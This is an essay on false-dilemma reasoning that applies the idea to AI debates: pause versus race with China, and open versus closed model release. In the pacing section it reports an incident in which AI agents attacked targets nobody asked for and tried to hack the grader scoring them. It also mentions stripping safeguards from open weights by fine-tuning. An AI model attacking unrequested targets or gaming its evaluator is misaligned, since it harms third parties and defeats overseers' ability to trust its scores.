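# False dilemmas and the "pause versus race" framing of AI

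## What a false dilemma is and how to test for one

A false dilemma is an argument that relies on a false dichotomy, which is a statement that wrongly presents two options as covering every case, as excluding each other, or both. Textbooks on critical thinking usually list it among the common fallacies, sometimes as the "either-or fallacy". Philosophers who study argument disagree about where the mistake lies. Psychologists have run experiments on the related habit of sorting a range of evidence into two bins. In debate about AI, the best-known candidate for a false dilemma is the claim that a country must either halt its AI development or race to stay ahead of its rivals.

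A simpler example comes from Jerry Cederblom and David Paulsen's textbook *Critical Reasoning* (2012), which Conces and Walters (2023) quote and analyze in *Something Called the ‘False Dilemma Fallacy’ (FDF)*. The argument is that we must either legalize drugs or keep building prisons and filling them with drug offenders, and that we should not keep building prisons, so we should legalize drugs. Speakers usually leave the second premise unstated because they expect everyone to agree with it. Cederblom and Paulsen point out that a government could also fine offenders or sentence them to community service. They explain that listeners are too distracted by their dislike of the prison option to ask whether there are others. The two options are also compatible, since a government could legalize cannabis and still build prisons for people who sell heroin.

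### Valid arguments with a bad premise

The drugs argument is a disjunctive syllogism: A or B; not A; therefore B. This form is valid, meaning that no argument of this form can have true premises and a false conclusion. If at least one of A and B is true, and A is false, then B must be true.

The other common form is the constructive dilemma. Its simple version is: A or B; if A then C; if B then C; therefore C. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, gives the example of someone whose boss treats a colleague unfairly. The employee either raises it with the boss or avoids the subject. If the employee raises it, the boss carries on out of resentment. If the employee avoids it, the boss carries on because nobody objects. Therefore, the boss carries on. In the complex version, the options lead to different results, so the conclusion is also an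 "or" statement, such as that the employee will suffer the same treatment or lose the colleague's trust. Both versions are valid too, because if one of A and B holds and each has its stated consequence, the conclusion follows. But the employee has overlooked a third option, which is that the personnel department could take the matter up.

So the conclusion follows from the premises in both forms, and the fault usually lies in the "or" premise. Govier (2007), in *Two is a Small Number*, suggests that the tidy structure is part of the problem because an argument that flows so easily draws attention away from its first premise. Tomić reserves the name "false dilemma" for the constructive dilemma and its relatives, and calls the misuse of the other form a "false disjunctive syllogism". Many handbooks use one name for both, which is convenient here because an incomplete "or" premise undermines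 both forms in the same way.

One mistake with "or" does lie in the inference, when someone reasons from "A or B" and "B" to "not A". Logicians normally use "or" inclusively, so that "A or B" is true when both hold, and on that reading the conclusion does not follow. Tomić gives the example of arguing that a country either keeps immigration at its present level or helps refugees close to the conflict they fled, and that because it helps the refugees, it does not keep immigration at its present level. But the country could do both. In Govier's example, a man could spend his money on a trip to Africa or on a summer school in Oxford, and he has registered for the summer school, so he is not going to Africa. That is good reasoning if the money covers only one of them, because the argument can then rely on the further premise that he cannot do both.

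An everyday either-or statement claims both that its options are exhaustive, meaning at least one must hold, and that they are exclusive, meaning no two can hold together. The inference "Not A, so B" requires only that the options be exhaustive, while "A, so not B" requires them to be exclusive. Finding out which claim a speaker is relying on before objecting avoids a good deal of argument.

The most common mistake in judging whether two options are exhaustive is to treat contraries as contradictories. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "the soup is hot" and "the soup is not hot". Two contraries cannot both be true, but they can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are both false if the soup is lukewarm. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, gives the example of "all dogs are black" and "no dogs are black", which are contraries and both false. The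 contradictory of "all dogs are black" is only "some dogs are not black". Govier thinks that language encourages the confusion, since "unhealthy" looks like the negation of "healthy", though many people are neither in good health nor ill. But people make the same mistake with "winners" and "losers", which have no negative prefix.

People often create a false dilemma by replacing one half of a true either/or statement with something narrower. "We legalize drugs or we do not" must be true, because each half is the negation of the other. But "we do not" covers prisons, fines, community service and doing nothing at all. A speaker who says "we legalize drugs or we keep building prisons" has replaced that varied set of policies with one of the least attractive, yet the new premise still sounds as undeniable as the old one.

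### Six ways a dichotomy can be false

Govier says the options in a true dichotomy must be both exhaustive and exclusive, and she counts at least six ways they can fail to be.

- The pair is not exhaustive. People are successes or failures, on this way of talking, though most are neither.
- The pair is not exclusive. Tomić's immigration case belongs here, since a country can do both things.
- The pair is neither exhaustive nor exclusive. Legalizing drugs or filling prisons fails on both counts.
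- The terms are ill-formed. "Nature or nurture" and "violence or non-violence" are so contested that nobody can say clearly what would fall on each side.
- The case is off the scale. Govier's example is the question whether the Green Party is on the left or the right. That scale measures attitudes to equality and liberty, and the party exists because of environmental problems, so calling it centrist would not help.
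- The matter is indeterminate. No court has yet ruled on some legal question, and until one does there is no answer for either side to be right about.

Off-scale cases need separate treatment because the remedy differs. Adding a middle option fixes a pair that leaves one out, but when something does not belong on the scale, adding a middle only repeats the error.

Indeterminacy is a more doubtful entry. Govier includes under it both matters that nothing has yet settled and matters that nobody can know, but not knowing which option holds is no evidence that the list of options is incomplete. A coin that has landed under a cup shows heads or tails even if no one can say which, so we can still reason from "heads or tails". Her other example is an old philosophical puzzle about a speckled hen. A person who glances at the hen may have a mental image with no definite number of speckles, neither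 odd nor even, but the hen itself has a definite number.

### Is it a formal fallacy?

Conces and Walters object to the usual account, on which a false dilemma has a valid form and a false premise. They define a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but is not, so no valid argument can be a fallacy. Charles Hamblin called this the standard definition in *Fallacies* (1970). They also deny that the premise has to be false, because "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false, and the existence of a third option does not establish that.

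Their example is the argument that Sweden and Finland must either stay vulnerable to Russia or join NATO, and that since they cannot stay vulnerable, they must join. This leaves out a third option, which is to add a mutual-defence clause like NATO's Article 5 to the two countries' own defence agreement. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, so "vulnerable or in NATO" turned out to be true despite the omitted option, which lends some support to Conces and Walters on this point.

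Conces and Walters propose writing the missing option into the premise and testing the argument again. Let L stand for staying vulnerable, N for joining NATO and B for the bilateral pact. The enlarged argument is "L or N or B; not L; therefore N." If L and N are false and B is true, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. They take this version to be the "real" argument and conclude that the false dilemma is a formal fallacy as well as an informal one.

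Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that they have tested a different argument. A recognized formal fallacy such as affirming the consequent (if P then Q; Q; therefore P) is invalid exactly as the speaker gave it, without any additions by a critic. If critics may enlarge premises, they can make any argument count as a formal fallacy, even modus ponens, one of the most secure forms in logic. Take the modus ponens argument "if C or D, then K; C or D; therefore K", and enlarge the second premise to "C or D or N". If N is true while C, D and K are false, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

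Tomić adds that the procedure does not always produce an invalid argument when an option is missing. For example, someone who wants to feel better can join either of two psychological programmes, each of which will help. If regular exercise is added as a third option, "you will feel better" still follows, because exercise helps too. But the omission matters to someone who dreads therapy. The effect of an extra option on a dilemma depends on where that option leads, which is a question about its content.

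Tomić has the better case on whether the fallacy is formal, because validity belongs to the argument someone actually made. On whether the premise is true, she and her critics, Conces and Walters, are closer than their exchange suggests. They quote her earlier statement that an incomplete disjunction is "therefore false", but in her reply she accepts that the original "or" can stay true after someone adds an option. In such cases, the false claim is the stronger one that no other option exists. Someone who says that Sweden and Finland must either stay vulnerable or join NATO means that they have no other option, and a workable pact would refute that whatever the two governments went on to do. The usual diagnosis of a false premise therefore still holds if one reads the premise as a claim about what is possible.

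### Positions shut out of the discussion

Lewiński argues that logicians can show where in the argument a false dilemma goes wrong, but that the fault itself lies in the content of the premises, which formal logic does not examine. He studies "polylogues", discussions among several parties who hold distinct positions. A yes-or-no question has two sides, but an open question, such as who should govern Egypt, has as many answers as there are parties with proposals.

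In Egypt's 2012 presidential election, Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood and Ahmed Shafiq, a former official of the Mubarak regime, both treated the contest as a straight choice between them. Shafiq offered stability against chaos, and Morsi offered the revolution against a corrupt regime. Another candidate, Hamdeen Sabahy, opposed both the old regime and Islamist domination. For Lewiński, the false dilemma is shutting someone like Sabahy out of the discussion, which breaks the basic rule that participants in a reasonable argument may not prevent one another from putting forward positions. Lewiński borrows his vocabulary from the philosopher Marcelo Dascal, whose *Dichotomies and Types of Debate* uses "dichotomization" for stressing that two poles are incompatible and have nothing between them. It uses "de-dichotomization" for showing that the opposition is weaker than a contradiction,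 or for working out an actual alternative. Dascal thinks dichotomization is not always bad, because holding to a dichotomy can sharpen the issue.

According to Govier, such a division hardens when people notice and name a difference, then insist that everything fall on one side or the other, and then begin to see those on the other side as opponents or, at the extreme, as less than human. Her example of polarization is George W. Bush's demand that others be "with us" or "with the terrorists." Judith Butler, quoted by Conces and Walters, objected that this demand made it untenable to oppose both.

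Lewiński's account explains how a false dilemma can be unfair to people as well as mistaken, but it does not cover when narrowing a discussion to two positions is justified. Sometimes it plainly is. "Morsi or Shafiq" misdescribed the election in May, when Sabahy was also running. He came third in that round, so the phrase was accurate for the June run-off, when the ballot had only two names and a voter who wanted neither could only abstain or spoil the paper.

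### Experiments on binary thinking

Some people suspect that humans evolved to think in twos. Govier finds the idea interesting but unproven, and remarks that Kant, Hegel, Peirce and Dewey all preferred threes. The experimental evidence is narrower. In six studies with 1,851 participants in all, Fisher and Keil (2018, *The Binary Bias*) found that people who summarize evidence tend to split a continuous range into two categories and compare the totals.

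The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one study in which Fisher and Keil randomly assigned 605 people to a topic drawn from scientific reports, eyewitness testimony, social judgements or consumer reviews. Each person saw 17 claims about how two things were related. For instance, one group of scientists had found that a new medication made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated the evidence as a whole. The researchers calculated an "imbalance score", the number of positive claims minus the number of negative ones, with strong and weak claims counting the same. Nine weak findings in favour and eight strong ones against would score plus one. The ratings correlated with this score and were also influenced by the first claim people saw. Other studies found the same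 pattern with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots, and in judgements about menu prices and factories' carbon emissions.

Later work tests the idea on product ratings rather than repeating these tasks. In a companion paper, *Seeing Stars*, Fisher, Newman and Dhar (2018) proposed that shoppers separate good ratings from bad ones and then pay too little attention to the difference between, say, four stars and five. *Weighting ratings* (Ocean, 2023) supports this only in part. Across two experiments, the average rating influenced people's judgements of quality most. In the first, a three-star review counted for about 4.6 stars, a four-star review for 4.1 and a five-star review for 4.8, so people treated everything from three stars up as much the same. But they distinguished between the lowest ratings, with two stars counting for about 2.1 and one star for 0.2. *Binary Binning* (2026) puts the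 boundary higher, since people judged products alike on a five-point scale and a two-way scale only when fours and fives counted as positive and everything else as negative.

Participants in these experiments summarized data and made judgments from it, and they lost the distinction between strong and weak evidence on the same side. Nobody asked them to decide whether to accept an argument with an "or" premise, or tested whether they would notice a missing option. Someone who groups evidence this way may well be more susceptible to a false dilemma, but these experiments do not establish that.

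### Two opposite errors, and four questions

Exposing a false dichotomy shows that another option exists, and people easily conclude from this that the other option is right. The argument to moderation is the fallacy of concluding that a position is correct because it lies between two others. If one engineer says that a bridge will bear forty tonnes and another says ten, that doesn't make it safe for a lorry of twenty-five tonnes. Choosing the midpoint also rewards exaggeration, since either side can shift it by taking a more extreme position. Fines might be a worse drug policy than legalization or prison, and one would have to look at how fines work to know.

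Calling a real choice false is also a mistake. Govier concedes that the accusation of false dichotomy is common, but she does not think all dichotomies are false, since any pair of contradictories makes a true one. Circumstances can also force a choice between mere contraries. A captain with enough fuel to reach either of two ports, but not both, has to pick one, even if there is a third port beyond the ship's range. In their own example, Conces and Walters admit that a pact between Sweden and Finland would not deter an attacker as well as NATO does, with its thirty-odd members, but they still call it a relevant third path. Whether it was relevant depends on how much deterrence the two countries needed, which a truth table cannot determine.

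Four questions help to tell the false choices from the real ones.

1. Must one of the two hold? The way to find out is to look for a case in which both are false. An argument that rejects one option in order to establish the other depends entirely on there being no such case.
2. Can both hold? Often they can in part, or at different times, or because different people do them. Then choosing one is no reason to give up the other.
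3. Are the terms clear and on one scale? If the two sides mean different things by a word, or if the options answer different questions, the terms need sorting out before anyone counts options.
4. Is the omitted option feasible and stable, or only conceivable? Someone must be able to carry it out with the time and means available, and it must last once adopted. A compromise that one party gains by abandoning may collapse into one of the original two options, and in that case the dichotomy was close to true all along.

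## Pause or race, and the fear of losing to China

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on, but "pause" is still the usual name for one side of the debate.

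The usual argument on the other side is about China. For the United States, it runs:

1. Either we pause or we race.
2. If we pause, China will take the lead.
3. We cannot tolerate a Chinese lead.
4. Therefore, we must race.

This is a disjunctive syllogism. Premises 2 and 3 together rule out pausing, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave much of this argument in September 2026. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he says that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. These claims are premises 2 and 3. He did not commit himself to premise 1, because he added that companies should slow down if they want to. Two days earlier, he had proposed that company leaders meet with Congress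 to work out "what the right balance is", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

So Johnson opposes a halt ordered by Congress and accepts a slowdown that companies choose. But Chinese developers would catch up by the same amount during six months of either, so the worry about helping China seems to apply equally to both. Johnson could reply that companies can end a voluntary slowdown in a day, while Congress might take months to repeal a law, but that is a reason to write an end date into the law.

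### Two meanings of "pause"

A pause can be unilateral, with one country stopping while others continue, or mutual. Scott Alexander's imaginary dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of people who confuse the two. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause that each can check and enforce. The opponent answers that China would win if America paused unilaterally. The supporter then suggests better objections: China might refuse, or sign and cheat, or the world might lose the benefits of AI. The supporter has at least a partial answer to each. For example, people could keep using existing chatbots, since the pause would cover only the training of new models. The opponent ignores these and keeps attacking the unilateral pause.

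The race argument fails in the same way when someone uses it against a mutual pause, because no single meaning of "pause" makes both premises plausible. If "pause" means a unilateral pause, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 leaves out mutual pauses. If "pause" includes mutual pauses, premise 2 is not true in general, because China also stops in a mutual pause. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Johnson's own remarks, since he was rejecting an emergency moratorium by Congress, which has no power to stop Chinese laboratories.

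Alexander's supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else. The supporter's claim fairly describes these campaigners, but one well-known plan begins with a pause before any deal with China.

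### Options between the two

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, and a country can decline to pause without racing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out one alternative in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He calls it pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

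Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

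His plan has three steps, which can overlap. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

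A sequel published at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), gives five principles for legislation. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) quotes the details of the first four.

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
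3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. The law would also pace the frontier of AI as a whole.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. (If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop.) The first reason applies to a unilateral pause, or to a mutual one that China secretly broke, but not to a mutual pause that both sides keep. The second is a serious objection, and a personal one for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned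 to cure a few years later. But a pause with an end date would only delay the benefits, and pacing delays them too. Most of the disagreement is about whether companies can build AI safely.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He dismisses the 2023 proposal because researchers could have learned little about the risks from the weak models available then, and so would have had little use for the extra time. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that safety probably requires an international agreement.

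The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. It would then proceed as slowly as it could without losing to China, alongside efforts to slow China down. The opening pause would be unilateral unless China joined it at once, but unlike stopping and hoping for the best, it has a purpose and a condition for ending.

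The group has also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay AI progress. In its model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. If it kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, the median delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These medians come from very wide distributions, and the estimate for the 60-to-90-day period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the figures are roughly right, the longer waiting period would provide less than half of the extra year Amodei hopes for, and his other measures would have to provide the rest.

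*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei's strategy of having Anthropic lead the industry so that other companies copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" even at their best, so he thinks that spreading them doesn't justify the acceleration. Amodei's strategy also means that a company can support pacing while racing its competitors.

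Another option is a pause that starts only when AI reaches a danger threshold. The supporter in Astral Codex Ten describes a mutual version, in which the two countries would first build the means of monitoring a pause. They would then agree on a red line that triggers it and on green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before resuming. Development would continue until someone crossed the red line. A conditional policy like this doesn't fit the "pause or race" framing, which requires choosing one or the other now.

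The threshold is hard to recognize. According to Lifland, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects arguments about whether a given model is too risky, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. A cap on computing power would avoid some of those arguments but would also restrict harmless research.

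### Why some people see no middle

An option between pausing and racing also has to be workable, and some people on both sides think that none is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If that is right, a careful company is about as dangerous as a reckless one, and slower development would only delay the disaster. They do not want one country to stop alone. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they want enough major powers to show willingness to halt that no country falls behind by agreeing. Their case against a middle course depends on their claim about present methods. Amodei rejects that claim, but he says he would stop if he thought AI could not be built safely.

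Critics of a pause say that it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for two years while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the ban ends, companies can combine the accumulated chips and methods in one enormous run, and capabilities advance more in a month than they otherwise would have in a year. Society would then have less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

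This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training, and Lifland's figures give it some support. Anthropic decided to delay a training run by six weeks while its research continued. In the AI Futures model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The remedy is to restrict research and computing power as well, and to lift the limits gradually. But a broader pause costs more and needs more monitoring, so people who fear a sudden jump may prefer pacing.

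The other objection is that any slowdown gives up the lead, but that depends on how large the lead is. If Chinese developers are eight months behind and advance at America's previous pace, they catch up after eight months of an American halt. If America instead slows to half speed, they need sixteen months to catch up, and a shorter slowdown shrinks the American lead without ending it. A country with no lead would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

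### How much a Chinese lead would matter

People who warn of a Chinese lead may mean the best model, the most advanced chips, or the widest military and commercial use of AI, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. Lifland estimates that the overall American lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. Both can be right, because Chinese companies can buy some American chips under licence and have rented computing power abroad, which the United States has just moved to restrict.

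The American case for staying ahead is partly defensive. Bessent says that hackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best protection is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Amodei fears authoritarian governments having the most powerful AI. These concerns are serious, but they support keeping a sufficient lead, which may be smaller than the largest one America could get. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills in Congress for that purpose.

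It is also possible for neither country to dominate. "Dominance" and "defeat" are contraries, which means they can't both be true of a country but can both be false, as when two countries stay close in the race. Even a clear lead may not bring dominance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still built its own.

The best reply is that AI may be different, because a system that speeds up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. That could happen, but it is also the situation in which Amodei thinks developers are most likely to lose control, so the lead would be most valuable when racing for it was most dangerous. Premise 3 covers only the danger of losing the race. One could argue just as validly that we must either pause or race, that racing risks losing control of AI, that we cannot tolerate that risk,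 and that we must therefore pause. If both arguments seem persuasive, it makes sense to look harder at their shared premise that pausing and racing are the only options.

Chinese officials have long described American chip controls as an attempt to contain their country, and they could easily say the same of a slowdown. Amodei would ask China to coordinate on safety while the United States kept its export controls, and the AI Futures Project's fallback plan includes slowing China down. Even a mutual pause would keep the United States ahead. Alexander's supporter, however, thinks that China has more reason to pause because it is losing. Whether a pause appeals to China depends largely on whether its leaders expect to fall further behind, which a pause would prevent, or to catch up, which it would also prevent.

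### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the governments did set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", their agreed term for AI, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House did not say what would count as an incident.

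Neither government agreed to slow down. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recounts that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that competition would not affect this. The Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

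These meetings are good evidence that two countries can compete and cooperate at once, but weaker evidence that a mutual slowdown is achievable, since an incident channel does not slow either side down. An agreement in which each side gave up progress it could have made would be a harder test.

### The race as a game

A simple game helps show when restraint makes sense. Two countries each choose to restrain or to race, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one country's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles swapped.

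| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| We restrain | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose first that a country gets 4 by racing while the other holds back, because the winner gains a great advantage, and 3 if both hold back. If the other country races, the first country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the best argument that a mutual pause would collapse.

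Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the lone racer also bears the risk of a disastrous accident. The best choice then depends on what the other side is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that it shows restraint. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and restraint is better above that. A country in this position does not want to race if it trusts the other side to show restraint, but it will race if it expects the other side to. Yudkowsky and Soares would change the numbers further. If every outcome in which anyone races is worth 0, racing is never better than restraint, and restraint is better whenever there is any chance that the other side will show restraint too.

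Verification can help in both versions. In the second, it gives each side more reason to believe that the other is restraining, which raises *p*. In the first, it can make cheating less rewarding. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheater early enough for the other side to start racing as well, so that both end up with 1. Cheating on a partner who restrains then has an average payoff of 4 − 3*q*, which is less than the 3 from restraining too once *q* is above one third. On these numbers, inspectors don't have to catch every cheater, but they do have to catch enough of them before their secret projects succeed.

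The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a good deal. China and the United States do not start from the same position, and companies inside each country are racing one another. Governments can also reconsider every month and respond to what the other has done, which makes restraint easier to sustain unless the first to build a superintelligence wins for good. Like premise 1, the game omits the options between its two moves. A country that slows by a tenth loses little if its rival cheats, and it can slow further once it sees its rival slow down too.

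## Open or closed models, innovation or regulation

A company that has trained an AI model must decide who can use it and how, and a government must decide what rules the company has to follow. In public debate, people often reduce the first decision to "open or closed" and the second to "innovation or regulation". Like "pause or race", both pairs leave out most of the options.

### Six levels of access

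People usually call an AI model open if it has open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and anyone can download and run them. Every other model then counts as closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced these two categories with six.

- **Fully closed.** Outsiders cannot use the system and may not know that it exists. Google announced its image generator Imagen without letting the public try it, so people could judge it only by the pictures Google chose to show.
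- **Gradual or staged.** The developer widens access over time. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, while it and outside partners studied possible harms.
- **Hosted.** Users type requests into a website or app, and the model runs on the developer's servers. ChatGPT began this way.
- **API.** Users' own programs can send requests to the model through an application programming interface, which lets a researcher run thousands of tests. Some developers also allow fine-tuning, or further training on the user's own examples. The developer can still monitor users and cut them off.
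- **Downloadable.** Users have the weights. With powerful enough hardware they can run the model privately, study its internals, retrain it and strip out its safeguards.
- **Fully open.** Users also have the training data, code and documentation, and could in principle rebuild the model. EleutherAI's GPT-J and the BigScience project's BLOOM were early examples.

Staged release differs from the other levels on this list because it moves a model through them over time. GPT-2, released this way, ended up downloadable. Developers can also limit access to people they have vetted. In 2026, Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, giving it first to a small group of trusted organizations so that they could prepare their defences. "Closed" therefore covers a model that no outsider can use, a chatbot that anyone can use and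 a model that customers can retrain.

Solaiman describes the main tension as between sharing power and controlling risk. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and less dependent on a few rich companies, but they are harder to keep away from people who would misuse them.

### What a release contains

A developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others private. The parts include the weights, training code, training data, documentation and a licence that sets out what users may do. Three recent releases combine these parts differently.

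In July 2026, the American AI company Thinking Machines released a model with 975 billion parameters. It made the full weights available, as announced in *Inkling* (2026), and published a model card, a document describing the model. Meta published the weights of its Llama 4 models in 2025 but, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), did not publish an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Anthropic kept the weights of Mythos Preview private but reported some of what the model could do. For example, it said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser.

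People need only the weights to change a model's behaviour, but they need the data and code to reproduce the model or check what it learned from. A developer could therefore publish a good deal about its data and tests while keeping the weights private, which would give auditors more to work with without giving anyone a copy to misuse. Solaiman warns, however, that training code and technical details can also help someone build a harmful system.

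Licences protect less than they seem to. Meta's terms prohibit military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes. They also object to calling such models "open source", a term that in science and software normally means much more than releasing the weights.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it could add beyond what existing tools already allow. If a model gives poor instructions for making a poison and a search engine finds better ones, the model's instructions add almost no risk, even if they look alarming.

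Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company applied this test to Inkling and a smaller version. Its staff first tested the models on weapons, hacking and other kinds of misuse. Four outside organizations then looked for problems, including a tendency to scheme or sabotage. Finally, the company trained variants to comply with harmful requests, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. These variants performed about as well on dangerous tasks as open-weight models that were already available. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

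The last test is the most informative because it uses the model a determined attacker would have. But the company was judging its own product, and it calls such testing an imperfect proxy for what a model can do in the real world.

Marginal risk is also a poor guide when many developers rely on it in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers each release a model 5 per cent more capable than the last. None of them adds much, but the tenth model is about 63 per cent more capable than the one they started from. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would catch this cumulative increase. If similar models are already available, one more adds little danger, but it also does less to spread power or help researchers.

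### Weights cannot be recalled

People who prefer a simple choice between open and closed models have a good counterargument. A developer can patch a hosted model, cut off an API user or withdraw the service, but once it publishes the weights, people can copy them forever. Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button". Users can remove the safeguards at little cost, and some weaken them by accident while fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose.

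At any moment, a model's weights are either public or not, so the choice between open and closed is a true dichotomy. But "not public" covers everything from complete secrecy to an API with fine-tuning, and a developer at any of those levels can publish the weights later. Publication can't be undone, so waiting makes sense when useful evidence is likely to arrive soon. Waiting also delays research that relies on open weights, such as the work that showed how shallow many safeguards are.

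Staged release makes use of the wait before a model's weights are published. Under Thinking Machines' proposed plan, defenders get early access so that they can patch their systems. Vetted groups can fine-tune the model or study its internals, and the public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights. The developer can stop at any stage if it finds something alarming.

Releasing a model in stages does not make the final release of its weights reversible. It also reveals only some kinds of misuse, since a person planning an attack has good reason to wait for a copy that nobody is monitoring. And the weights can leak before their planned release, as Stable Diffusion's did 12 days after Stability AI first offered the image generator as a hosted service.

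A developer also controls only its own model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If a rival publishes an equivalent model in five months, a nine-month programme like GPT-2's gives defenders only a five-month head start.

Some protection may survive publication. The UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and Oxford University found that filtering harmful material out of a model's training data could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, with little loss of performance. Filtering seems most promising in biology, where dangerous work often depends on particular protocols and results that a model must have read. It would probably help less with hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as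 ordinary programming. Thinking Machines warns that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge itself. Users could also supply the missing documents.

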